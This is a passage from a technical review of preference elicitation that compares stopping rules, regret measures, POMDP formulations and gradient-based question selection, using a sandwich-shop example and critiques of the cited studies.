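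Wang and colleagues also treat errors inconsistently. They update beliefs with a logistic model in which utilities run from 0 to 1 and s is 1, so even someone comparing the best conceivable option with the worst would choose wrongly 27% of the time. But their search predicts answers from the share of possible preferences that favour each option, as if the answers would contain no errors. Their experiment varied the number of options, criteria and questions, but not the error rate.

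Wang and colleagues also measured only uncertainty, not the regret of the final recommendation. A tree search could instead use the expected utility of the final recommendation as its reward. In the example with two possible values of t, it could then find that two questions about ham and duck are worth asking together, even though neither is worth asking alone.

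## When should the questions stop, and what should be recommended?

After each answer, a procedure has to choose an option to recommend and decide whether to ask another question. Both choices depend on how it measures the harm of a poor recommendation, and the two common measures can lead to different choices.

### Highest expected utility or minimax expected regret?

Chajewska and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Bourdache and colleagues recommend the minimax expected regret option, the one whose largest pairwise expected regret is smallest.

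Choosing the highest expected utility is the same as choosing the lowest expected loss. The expected loss of an option x is

E[max f_w(y)] − E[f_w(x)]

where the maximum is over all options y. The first term is the average utility of someone who knows her weights exactly. It doesn't depend on x, so the option that maximises the second term minimises the difference. In the sandwich shop with a uniform prior, the first term is 7.95, so the expected loss is 0.95 for cheese and ham, 1.95 for fish and 2.95 for duck.

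An option's largest pairwise expected regret never exceeds its expected loss. Under any weights, an option cannot trail one rival by more than it trails the best option, and averaging over the weights preserves this inequality. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for ham. Cheese beats ham when t is below 0.5, for an average loss of 0.5, and duck beats it when t is above 0.7, for an average loss of 0.45. Ham's expected loss is the sum of these, 0.95, but its largest pairwise expected regret is only the larger one, 0.5.

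A threshold of 0.6 on regret would therefore end the interview before the first question, but the same threshold on expected loss would not. The gap between the two measures can be much wider with many options, because a hundred rivals might each beat the recommendation under a different small set of weights. The method that keeps one probability per option uses a third version of regret, which assumes the worst case within each option's interval and raises ham's regret to 1.

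The two rules can also recommend different options. Suppose the decision maker errs at a constant rate of 20% and says that she prefers duck to cheese. Starting from the uniform prior, her answer gives the following values:

| Option | Expected utility | Expected loss | Largest pairwise expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 6.34 | 1.78 | 1.72 |
| Duck | 6.66 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Fish | 6.67 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
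| Ham | 7.00 | 1.11 | 0.87 |

Ham has the highest expected utility, but minimax expected regret selects fish, which isn't the best sandwich under any weights. It selects fish because no single rival beats fish by much on average, although some rival beats it whatever the weights are. If the shop ran out of duck, the regret rule would switch from fish to ham, even though duck wasn't its choice.

If we trust the probabilities, we have little reason to give up a third of a point here. A procedure can use minimax expected regret to choose its questions and then recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

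### Stopping at a threshold

Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss falls below a threshold. To estimate that loss, they draw many utility functions from the posterior, find the best strategy for each, and average how far the current recommendation falls short of it. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit on the number of draws needed. For example, Ham's loss cannot exceed 3, so 4,500 draws are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Chajewska and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation to choose questions, but they calculate the loss from the true posterior, so the approximation cannot make the procedure stop too early.

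On average, a question lowers the expected loss by exactly its expected value of information, so the expected loss cannot rise on average. A particular answer can still raise it, which cannot happen to the worst-case bound of the robust approach. In the example above, the answer "duck" raised the expected loss from 0.95 to 1.11 because it cast doubt on the earlier recommendations without making a good alternative certain.

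Bourdache and colleagues suggest stopping when the minimax expected regret falls below a percentage of its initial value. In their experiments they instead stopped when it stabilised, or after 15 questions. A stable value can be misleading. Under the constant-error model, a "ham" answer followed by a "duck" answer returns every regret to its starting value, so a procedure that compared the values two questions apart would see no change and might stop while the choice was still unresolved. Stability is also weak evidence that the recommendation is good. In one of their problems, which involved allocating resources to people, the recommendations' scores levelled off after about four questions, at only 0.86 out of 1 in the worst case.

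### Stopping when one option is probably the best

Another rule is to stop when the current leader is very likely to be the best option. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) develops such a rule for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method in which people say how many times better one option is than another. Its model assumes that the logarithm of each stated ratio equals the true difference plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ.

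After each answer, they calculate the probability that each rival is really better than the leader. This depends on three quantities:

- the estimated gap between the two options
- the estimated size of the errors
- the effective resistance, which measures how directly the answers compare the two options. It is 1 if there has been only a single direct comparison, 2 if the only link is through a third option, and lower if several routes connect them.

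The sum of these probabilities over all rivals is an upper bound on the probability that the leader is not the best. In an example with seven drinks, water ranked first after six initial comparisons, with a bound of 35%. Two more answers lowered the bound to 4.9%, so a procedure with a 10% limit would stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

This rule wastes questions on near-ties. If t is 0.69, ham is worth 7 and duck 6.9, and establishing which is better could take a very long interview, though choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore allow a tolerance and stop when the probability of losing more than 5% is at most 10%. They also stop after 2n additional questions for n options, even if the probability is still too high. The table shows the results of simulations with 1,000 runs per row. A σ of 0.5 means a typical judgement is wrong by a factor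 of about 1.6.

| Options | σ | Runs that met the 10% limit | Share of those runs with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule saved 11–36% of the additional questions on average. All failure rates were below the intended 10%, but this depended on a cautious prior for the size of the errors. When the prior assumed errors half as large, the failure rate at σ = 0.5 rose to 17–18%. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also recommend telling the user why the questions ended, because a run that reaches the limit of 2n questions has not met the 10% criterion.

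Checking the evidence after every answer and stopping as soon as it looks good does not invalidate a posterior probability, provided the prior and the response model are right. The questions and the decision to stop depend only on earlier answers, which the posterior already takes into account. In classical statistics, stopping this way makes false conclusions more common.

For a guarantee to hold for every possible decision maker, and not just on average over the prior, the stopping threshold must rise as questions accumulate. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses such a threshold to find the best k options. The threshold rises at most logarithmically with the number of questions, while the evidence eventually grows in proportion to that number, so the procedure always stops.

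The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, as Wang and colleagues do in their tree search. The decision maker knows in advance how long the interview will take, but easy cases get as many questions as hard ones. Varying the number may make little difference in practice. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared their stopping rule with fixed numbers of questions at least as large as the rule's average. Their rule found the best option significantly more often in 3 of 12 comparisons, all with the smallest errors, and never significantly less often.

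### When is a question worth its cost?

None of these rules compares the benefit of another question with the effort of answering it. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a survey of recommendation systems, lists mental effort, a sense of intrusion and delay among the burdens on the user. If we can express these burdens in units of utility, a natural rule is to stop when no question has an expected value of information greater than its burden.

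This rule can stop too early, even when the answers contain no errors. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. Six of the available decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh gives a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

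At first all six pairs are equally likely, so the safe decision is best. Suppose one answer reveals that the user likes the first outcome. Her pair could still be either of two, and gambling on one of them has an expected utility of ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.725. The safe decision's utility is 0.75, so the recommendation doesn't change. No single question has any value, so the one-step rule recommends the safe decision without asking anything. But two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the utility to 0.95. At Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking them would subtract only about 0.05 in total.

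The value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. If it did, asking the best single question each time would achieve at least 63% of the value of the best possible set of questions. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that diminishing returns can fail for decisions, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) finds the same pattern when measurements are used to choose the best of several alternatives. It points out that, as a result, when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements equally.

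Radner and Stiglitz described this problem in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the problem depends on how we measure the amount of information, and that under one natural measure the first small amount always has value. This doesn't help an interviewer much, because an interviewer can't ask part of a question, and the decision maker's error rate determines how much each answer reveals.

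Expected loss gives a safe limit in the other direction, because no series of questions can gain more than the current expected loss. Even perfect knowledge would only remove that loss. Stopping is certainly right if the expected loss is less than the disutility of asking one question, and asking is certainly right if some question's value exceeds its disutility. Otherwise, the procedure has to look further ahead.

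*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) uses the statistical properties of large samples to estimate the value of a long series of observations without working through every possible sequence.

### Elicitation as a decision problem of its own

Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a model of repeated decisions about something that can be observed only indirectly. It has four parts:

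- **States:** the decision maker's possible utility functions. The true one is hidden and never changes.
- **Actions:** asking any query or recommending any option. A recommendation ends the process.
- **Observations:** her answers, with probabilities given by the response model. Boutilier uses a fixed chance of a mistaken "yes" and a fixed chance of a mistaken "no".
- **Rewards:** each query q has a cost c(q), and recommending x pays its true utility to her.

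If P is the current distribution, P_a the distribution after answer a, and γ a discount factor of at most 1, the value of being in a state of belief P is the larger of

- max E[f_w(x)], over all options x
- max [−c(q) + γ Σ P(a) V(P_a)], over all queries q

The first line is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of asking the best question and acting optimally from then on. This is a Bellman equation, in which the value V appears on both sides. Solving it gives the best question, the best recommendation and the right time to stop, so stopping requires no separate threshold.

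We can solve a small case by hand. Take the last section's example in which no single question has any value, with a 10% chance that duck is best, a 90% chance that ham is, and a 20% error rate. Suppose each question costs 0.05 points and there is no discounting. Only the lead of "duck" answers over "ham" answers matters, and the best plan is:

| Lead of "duck" | Probability that duck is best | Best action |
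|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | Recommend ham |
| 0 | 10% | Ask |
| 1 | 31% | Ask |
| 2 | 64% | Ask |
| 3 | 88% | Recommend duck |

This plan takes 1.76 questions on average and raises the expected utility of the recommendation by 0.14, at an average cost of 0.09. The first question is worth asking at any cost per question below 0.079, although asking it alone would not raise the expected utility.

Realistic problems are much harder, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and gamble questions, and a belief is a distribution over all those functions. Boutilier represents beliefs as mixtures of simple pieces, such as uniform distributions. Each answer can split every piece in two, so there may be 2^t pieces after t questions, and the procedure has to discard or merge some.

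The method does most of its computation before the interview. It draws random beliefs and questions, uses the Bellman equation to estimate the value of each, and fits a quadratic function to the results. On a 2002 computer, this took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The average error in satisfying the equation was about 2.5%. Choosing a question during the interview then took a few hundredths of a second.

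However, the method contains a mistake. The fitted functions cover only single pieces, and Boutilier states that a question's value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the separate pieces. This holds for a recommendation but generally not for a question, because the procedure must choose one action after the answer without knowing which piece contains the truth. In the example with two values of t, a question that reveals nothing is worth 7 minus its cost, but the averaging formula makes it worth 7.2 (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 9) minus its cost, as if the procedure could then recommend ham or duck as appropriate.

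The formula therefore makes questions look too valuable. Boutilier reports that the procedure frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and attributes this to the rough quadratic approximation. The faulty formula probably contributed too. The paper shows that the calculations are feasible, but it doesn't report the number of questions or the final losses for comparison with the one-step method.

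### What does the procedure converge to?

Even with many questions, a procedure often can't learn the decision maker's weights, and it doesn't need to. The six possible questions in the sandwich shop have boundaries at t = 0.5, 0.625, 0.643, 0.667, 0.7 and 0.75, which divide the range into seven intervals. Under the constant-error model, someone with t = 0.8 answers every question with the same probabilities as someone with t = 0.9, so no number of answers can distinguish them, but duck is best for both.

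Logistic or probit errors are more informative, because their frequency depends on the size of the utility gap. If the noise level is known and the errors are independent, enough answers to the same question would determine t exactly.

This matters for stopping rules based on the weights. Canal and colleagues analyse a rule that stops when the volume of the posterior falls below a threshold, which makes sense when the aim is to locate someone's preferences precisely. When the aim is to recommend a sandwich, the questions could continue long after duck was almost certainly best, and under the constant-error model they might never stop.

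A more relevant goal is for the probability of the best option to approach 1. A correct answer never lowers this probability under the polyhedra rule. When the rule updates the best option's polyhedron, it multiplies the polyhedron's probability by δ. The average multiplier over all the uncut polyhedra is at most δ, so rescaling restores at least as much as the multiplication removed. This doesn't prove convergence, because the argument covers only correct answers, and even those may leave the probability unchanged.

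For the posterior to concentrate on the right option, four conditions are normally enough:

1. The prior gives some probability to the true weights or to others that lead to the same answers.
2. The response model is correct.
3. Errors are independent.
4. The procedure keeps asking questions that distinguish the truth from each serious rival.

The choice of questions can violate the fourth condition. In the example with a 10% chance that duck is best, every question has a one-step value of zero, so a procedure that asks only questions with positive one-step value would stop learning.

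Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proves a stronger result that also gives a rate. Exactly one of N hypotheses is true. In preference elicitation, each hypothesis could be a group of weights that give the same answer to every question, such as one of the seven intervals in the sandwich shop. The result assumes that the true error rate is at most α < 1/2 and that errors are independent even when a question is repeated. Beliefs are updated with the constant-error model, using an assumed error rate β (1 − δ in the earlier notation).

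Nowak tracks the odds against the truth, which are the total probability of the false hypotheses divided by that of the true one. If β is at least α, these odds never rise on average, whatever questions the procedure asks. The calculation is simple when all the false hypotheses predict the wrong answer. A correct answer then multiplies the odds against the truth by β/(1 − β), and a wrong answer multiplies them by (1 − β)/β. If α is 0.2, the average multiplier is:

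| Assumed error rate β | Average multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |

The guarantee therefore works best when the procedure assumes more errors than actually occur. With β = 0.1, the true preferences would still gain probability in most interviews, but occasional runs of mistakes would lower that probability so much that the average would get worse.

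Nowak proves that the chance of choosing a false hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of questions if β is strictly above α and two other conditions hold. First, any two questions must be connected by a chain in which each step changes the prediction of only one hypothesis. Second, there must be a mix of questions to which no hypothesis gives the same answer nearly every time. When no question divides the probability evenly, the procedure chooses at random between two neighbouring questions whose more probable answers are opposite.

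A short list of options may not meet these conditions, because it limits the questions that can be asked. Nowak gives an example with three questions and six hypotheses, in which switching from any question to another changes the predicted answer for four of the six hypotheses. The bound is also too loose to use as a stopping rule. With 100 hypotheses and a 20% error rate, it requires at least 150 questions to guarantee that the chance of failure is at most 5%.

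### When the model excludes the truth

If the prior or the aggregation function excludes the true preferences, the posterior usually still concentrates, but on whichever weights best predict the answers to the questions asked. Those weights can depend on which questions are asked, even when there are many.

The person who judges a sandwich mainly by its strongest point ranks the four duck, cheese, fish, ham, and no weighted sum fits this ranking. If a procedure with a constant-error model asks her all six questions equally often, values of t above 0.75 agree with four of her six answers, more than any other values do. The procedure becomes almost certain that t is in this range and correctly recommends duck. If it only compares cheese with ham and with fish, it becomes almost certain that t is below 0.5 and wrongly recommends cheese. Any stopping rule based on the posterior would end the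 questioning in both cases.

A wrong response model can be just as harmful. For example, the misread menu pushes her error rate on some questions about ham above one half.

Nowak proposes a safeguard that divides the questions into three equal parts. The first part uses the noisy search to select a hypothesis. The second asks random questions and selects the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest answers. The third asks random questions on which these two hypotheses disagree, and keeps whichever predicts the answers better. After n questions, the expected error rate of the final choice exceeds that of the better of the two by at most √(3/n), even if the true hypothesis is not among those considered.

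That margin is 10 percentage points after 300 questions but 32 after 30, so the guarantee is weak for an interview of ordinary length. The guarantee also limits only how often the chosen hypothesis mispredicts her answers, which may not correspond to how much utility she loses from the recommendation.

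## What if there are too many options to list?

All the procedures so far work through a list of options. In many decisions the list would be too long to write, because each option is a combination of smaller choices. For example, a manager with a fixed budget and 100 proposed projects has to choose a set of projects, and the number of possible sets is enormous.

This is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to maximise total value without exceeding a weight limit. Bourdache and colleagues use knapsacks with 100 items and a limit of half the items' total weight. Any selection and the items it leaves out together make up the total weight, so at least one of the two is within the limit. This means at least half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 6 × 10²⁹, are feasible. Several million of these are Pareto-optimal. The same researchers' earlier method compares every pair of options.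 It handled 100 options, which make 4,950 pairs, but three million options would make 4.5 trillion.

Assignment problems grow just as fast. If any number of people can share a resource, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ ways to give each of 50 people one of five resources.

If we knew the weights, we wouldn't need a list. We could combine the criteria into a single value for each item, and an integer-programming solver would find the best selection without examining every possible one. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so some large cases may take very long, but solvers usually handle 100 items easily. Minimizing maximum regret is more difficult because we need an option that does well against every possible rival. *An Iterated Dual Substitution Approach for Binary Integer Programming Problems* (2020) notes that the minimax regret version of the knapsack problem belongs to a class believed to be harder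 still. Even checking one option's maximum regret means searching through all its rivals.

### Writing expected regret in a form a solver accepts

Bourdache and colleagues' solution is to write expected regret as a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, some variables must be whole numbers, and the objective and all the constraints are linear. They draw m weight vectors from the current Gaussian distribution, which they update after each answer by filling in hidden utility gaps. The pairwise expected regret of x against y then becomes an average over the sample:

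R(x, y) = (1/m) Σ max{0, f_w(y) − f_w(x)}

The maximum is not linear, so they add a variable b for each sampled w, which must be 0 or 1. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If d is the gap f_w(y) − f_w(x), the constraint is

d ≤ b ≤ d + 1

When d is 0.3, b must lie between 0.3 and 1.3, so it is 1. When d is −0.2, b must lie between −0.2 and 0.8, so it is 0. The product b × d therefore always equals max{0, d}.

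That product still multiplies two unknowns, b and f_w(y). A further variable p replaces b × f_w(y), with three constraints:

- p ≤ b
- p ≤ f_w(y)
- p ≥ b + f_w(y) − 1

If b is 0, these force p to be 0. If b is 1, they force p to equal f_w(y). Everything is now linear, and there are two programs to solve:

- **The rival program** takes a fixed recommendation x and finds the feasible y with the largest R(x, y).
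- **The recommendation program** takes a set A of rivals and finds the feasible x whose largest regret against any member of A is smallest. It minimises a number t, subject to t ≥ R(x, y) for every y in A.

If A contained every option, the recommendation program would give the minimax expected regret directly, but it would need at least 2⁹⁹ of these constraints.

### A growing set of challengers

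The procedure starts with a small set A. It solves the recommendation program, gives the result to the rival program to find the strongest rival, and adds that rival to A. It repeats these steps until the strongest rival is already in A.

The sandwich shop is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the sample consists of five flavour weights, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and A starts with duck alone:

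| Round | Rivals in A | Recommendation | Largest regret against A | Strongest rival of all | Regret against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duck | Duck | 0 | Cheese | 2.88 |
| 2 | Duck, cheese | Ham | 0.48 | Cheese | 0.48 |

In the first round, duck looks perfect because it is compared only with itself. The rival program finds that cheese beats duck by 2.88 on average, so cheese is added to A. Ham is then the best recommendation, and its strongest rival is already in A, so the search ends without adding fish.

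The final answer is exact for the sample because the two regret columns give lower and upper bounds on the true minimax expected regret. The regret against A is a lower bound, since leaving out rivals can never raise a recommendation's maximum regret. The regret against the strongest rival overall is an upper bound, since it is the actual maximum regret of an available option. When the strongest rival is already in A, the two bounds are equal, so both equal the true value. The process must end because there are finitely many options and each unfinished round adds a new one to A.

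(The printed proof contains a false step, although the result is correct. It states that the final recommendation also has the smallest possible regret against its strongest rival. Ham has a regret of 0.48 against cheese, but cheese has none against itself.)

This technique is called column and constraint generation because each new rival adds variables (columns) as well as constraints. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an earlier method for sequential decisions that also alternates between a main program and a search for the most violated constraint. That method usually needed relatively few constraints. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) uses column and constraint generation for worst-case regret.

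With 100 sampled weight vectors, each rival adds 200 variables and 601 constraints to the recommendation program. Grouping the vectors into 20 clusters, as described earlier, reduces this to 40 variables and 121 constraints. The initial A contains the best option for each cluster centre, and finding these options takes at most 20 ordinary knapsack calculations.

Clustering can make regret look smaller than it is. Suppose a cluster contains the flavour weights 0.5 and 0.9, so its centre is 0.7. Duck is 2 points worse than ham at 0.5 and 2 points better at 0.9, which gives ham an average regret of 1. At the centre the two sandwiches tie, so ham's regret is 0. Averaging the weights before calculating regret never increases it, so a rule that stops the questions once regret falls below a threshold may stop them slightly too soon.

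The recommendation program is also larger than necessary. Because it minimises regret, it could represent each max{0, d} with one continuous variable that must be at least 0 and at least d. Minimising would lower that variable to max{0, d} without any b or p. Only the rival program needs the binary variables, because it maximises regret.

### How well it packs a knapsack

Bourdache and colleagues generated 50 knapsack problems with five criteria and simulated a decision maker for each. The procedure asked at most 15 questions. They scored each recommendation by dividing its utility under the true weights by the highest utility possible.

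When none or 16% of the answers were wrong, the average final score was at least 0.98. When 24% were wrong, it was at least 0.96. At that error rate, three quarters of the problems had a score of 0.95 or more from the sixth question onwards. The average wait between questions was about 4 seconds.

Each item weighs between 1 and 20 and has a random utility on each criterion, so light items are good choices whatever the decision maker wants. A knapsack packed by weighting the five criteria equally, without asking her anything, would score about 0.9 on average. Compared with that baseline, the questions achieved about 60% of the possible improvement at the higher noise level and about 80% at the lower level.

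Most of the wrong answers must also have been minor mistakes, made between selections of nearly equal value. Under the probit model with σ = 0.02, a 24% chance of error corresponds to a utility gap of 0.014, about 3.5% of the value of the best knapsack.

For comparison, they ran a robust method with the higher noise level. It used fewer questions, but its score never exceeded 0.94 and was at most 0.9 in three quarters of the problems. In most cases the decision maker would have done about as well by skipping the interview and using the equal-weights knapsack.

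That is surprisingly poor, even for a method that treats every answer as correct. If 24% of answers are wrong, about a quarter of interviews should contain no mistake in the first five questions (0.76⁵ = 0.25). In those interviews a robust method ought to get close to the best knapsack, yet this one did so in none of the 50. Something besides wrong answers, such as a loose stopping rule, may have worsened its results, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the Bayesian method.

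The simulation limits what we can conclude about real people because the true weights always put everything on one criterion. Bourdache and colleagues had a fair reason for this, since unbalanced weights make the first recommendation worse, but it leaves only five possible decision makers. If they never erred, four comparisons between the best knapsacks for each criterion would identify any of them. The experiment didn't include anyone who cares about all five criteria to different degrees. Such a person starts with a better recommendation but presents finer trade-offs.

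The simulated answers also came from the same probit model that the procedure uses for updating. The simulations therefore did not test how the procedure handles people who misread an item and repeat the mistake, or who sometimes press the wrong button on an easy question.

### The assignment result

The results for assignment problems were much weaker. The procedure had to assign each of 50 people one of five resources, with at most 15 people per resource and five kinds of cost to minimise. Average scores levelled off from the fourth question, and at the worst noise level they stayed around 0.86.

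Here the score is (1 − the recommendation's cost) / (1 − the lowest possible cost). If the costs were generated as described, a random assignment would have an average cost of 0.2 and the best assignment about 0.07. A random assignment would therefore score about 0.86, and one optimised for equal weights would score about 0.92 without any questions.

The procedure may have learned nothing useful, or the problem may have differed from its description. Bourdache and colleagues explain the quick levelling-off by saying that, for someone who cares only about criterion i, every assignment that avoids resource i costs nothing. This explanation treats criteria and resources as the same. In the problem as described, every resource has a cost on every criterion, so almost no assignment would be free.

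The noise values are inconsistent too. The paper describes the experiment as using σ = 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and attributes the worst score to 0.01, but it reports computing times for σ = 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The assignment experiment shows that the calculation is fast, at 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per question, but provides little evidence about the quality of the recommendations.

### Climbing towards a good question

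A computer can store an online catalogue of a million books and scan it in a fraction of a second, but it can't evaluate all 500 billion pairs of books that a question could compare. Vendrov and colleagues avoid evaluating every pair by letting the question contain imaginary options. Each option is a list of numbers, such as scores on criteria or coordinates that a model learned from people's ratings, and utility is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the numbers can take any value, the computer can use calculus to work out how to improve the question.

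Let x₁, …, x_k be the options in the question and y₁, …, y_k the recommendations that would follow each answer. For a sample of m weight vectors, the expected utility of the recommendation after the question is

(1/m) Σ_w Σ_i P(x_i | w) × f_w(y_i)

Subtracting the expected utility of the present recommendation gives the expected value of information. With logistic errors, the formula changes smoothly as the options change. Gradient ascent uses this to improve the question step by step:

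1. Start from some set of imaginary options.
2. Calculate how the formula would change if each number in each option rose slightly.
3. Move all the numbers a short distance in the direction that raises the value fastest.
4. Repeat until the value stops rising, then replace the imaginary options with real ones.

The options need a size limit. Without one, the search could raise the value forever by generating better and better products, and by widening the differences between them until the decision maker almost never made a mistake.

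The simplest version uses the same options for the question and the recommendations. This relies on Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem that the best shortlist is also a best question, or close to one when the answers have logistic errors. A more accurate version improves the question while holding the recommendations fixed, then looks up the best real recommendation for each answer, and repeats.

### Returning to real options

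Replacing each imaginary option with the most similar real one at the end of the search can make the question useless. Suppose the search in the sandwich shop ends with two imaginary sandwiches, one with 7.6 for flavour and 5.6 for price, the other with 6.4 and 7.4. The question is informative because the decision maker prefers the tastier one if t is above 0.6. But ham is the nearest real sandwich to both, so she would be asked to compare ham with ham.

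Vendrov and colleagues instead replace each imaginary option with the real option they would recommend if she chose the imaginary one. With a uniform prior and no errors, the average t after she chooses the tastier sandwich is 0.8, so the procedure would recommend duck. After the other answer the average is 0.3, and it would recommend cheese. The new question is therefore duck or cheese, which is the most valuable question in the shop. By the same theorem, this replacement never lowers the value of an error-free question, and can lower it only slightly when errors are logistic. If two answers lead to the same recommendation, the procedure uses the next-best option for one of them.

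Nadagouda and colleagues also found that replacing options one at a time works badly for pairs. Their method maximises information gain instead of the value of information. It centres the imaginary pair on the current best estimate of the decision maker's ideal point and separates the two options along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain.

To choose a real pair, they rank all pairs of real options by how much less information each would give than the imaginary pair. They estimate this loss from the curvature of the information gain or, when there are many dimensions, from how far the pair's midpoint and separation are from the ideal. They then calculate the exact information gain for only the most promising pairs. In a simulation with 10 dimensions, the curvature method matched a full search. Choosing from the nearest neighbours did equally well with 500 options but stopped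 improving early with 100, where the nearest real option is often far away. Ranking each pair is quick, but the method still has to rank every pair, so it wouldn't work for a million books.

### Is the gradient worth the trouble?

In Vendrov and colleagues' simulation with 5,000 random options and 10 attributes, the alternating method took five questions to cut the average regret from 10.45 to 1, while three simpler methods took seven. The alternating method's first question had 97% of the value of the best possible question, which the researchers found by exhaustive search.

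The advantage disappeared on real data. With 1,682 films from the MovieLens ratings, the alternating method took six questions to reduce regret to a tenth of its initial value, the same as exhaustive search. A method with no optimisation, which draws two weight vectors at random from the current beliefs and asks about the film that scores highest under each, took five. Exhaustive search was best only for the first two questions, probably because it looks only one question ahead.

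On a larger dataset of books from Goodreads, the results depended on where the search started, because there are many local peaks, where every small change makes the question worse even though a better one exists elsewhere. The gradient methods fell behind when they started from options chosen to split the sampled weight vectors into equal groups. They were competitive when they started from the favourites of randomly drawn users, which are the questions the simple method uses.

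The main reason to use the gradient is therefore its speed. The table gives the seconds needed to choose one question. The greedy method starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then adds whichever option most improves the shortlist.

| Options | Sampled weight vectors | Options per question | Greedy | Alternating gradient | Simplest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 | 943 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
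| 200,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 2 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

Exhaustive search took more than a day for the 1,682 films. The greedy method was faster than either gradient method up to a million options with a small sample, and slower only in the last two rows.

These experiments hardly tested tolerance for wrong answers. The longer version of Vendrov and colleagues' paper gives the logistic noise as s = 0.1 for the random options and 0.01 for the films. At s = 0.1, when two options differed in utility by 1, less than a tenth of the initial regret, the simulated user would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 answers. Only near-ties could have caused errors, so we can't judge from these results how the method would perform with the 16–24% error rates in the knapsack experiment.

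### Questions that mention only some attributes

People often can't compare whole options, such as two films they haven't seen or two cars that differ in dozens of ways. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also construct partial questions, such as "comedy or drama?", which ask the decision maker to assume everything else is equal. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the attributes left out cancel, so the response model uses only the ones mentioned.

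The search gives every attribute a value between 0 and 1 in each imaginary option. A penalty pushes a fixed number of attributes towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The penalty starts small and grows by 10% at each of 100 steps, so the search can explore mixtures before narrowing to a few attributes. At the end, the question includes only the attributes with the highest values.

They tested this on 10,307 films described by 100 tags, such as "action" and "weird". The method came close to the best possible first question when the question offered only a few options and each option mentioned one tag. A greedy method did better with larger questions and several tags per option. This is disappointing because a computer can already find the best small questions by exhaustive search, since 100 tags make only 4,950 pairs. The test also covered only the first question, not the final recommendation.

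An informative tag may still make a poor question. In an example from Vendrov and colleagues, one question used the tag "predictable", which separates people's tastes well in the data. But they note that people who like such films would probably not describe them that way.

### Later work and the choice between the two routes

Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, use gradient ascent to choose questions for a film recommender. Each question asks either which film someone prefers or whether she wants more or less of some quality, such as romance. They simplify the calculation with a formula from earlier work by Bıyık and colleagues. If v is the average weight vector after an answer, the best possible film vector of a given length points in the same direction as v, and its utility is its length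 times the length of v. The search can calculate this utility without looking up any films, but it is an upper limit, so it overstates a question's value when no real film's vector points that way. They aimed to generate 100,000 artificial conversations and didn't compare the method with other ways of choosing questions.

When the options are continuous, such as the settings of a machine, there is no need to return to a list. Nadagouda and colleagues used their imaginary pairs directly to tune a simulated robot, and it followed its path more accurately than with randomly chosen questions. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for the value of a comparison in this setting. Researchers had considered this calculation intractable because the posterior is not Gaussian. Choosing comparisons with the formula often worked better than existing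 criteria, but Wu and Gardner also present a case where it did poorly. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the value of information to decide whether to ask an expert for a comparison or take a direct measurement, which uses more resources. It treats any flaw in the expert's understanding as random noise, which is risky if the flaw is systematic.

For discrete options, the two main routes make different approximations:

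| | Bourdache and colleagues | Vendrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the question | Test the recommendation against its strongest rival | Maximise the value of information one question ahead |
| Beliefs | 20 cluster centres from 100 draws | A sample of 100 or more weight vectors |
| Search for the question | Exact for those centres, among real options | Local, among imaginary options |
| What the options must allow | A linear description that a solver can handle | A list that a computer can scan |
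| Largest test | About 2⁹⁹ options, 5 criteria | 1,000,000 options, 50 coordinates |

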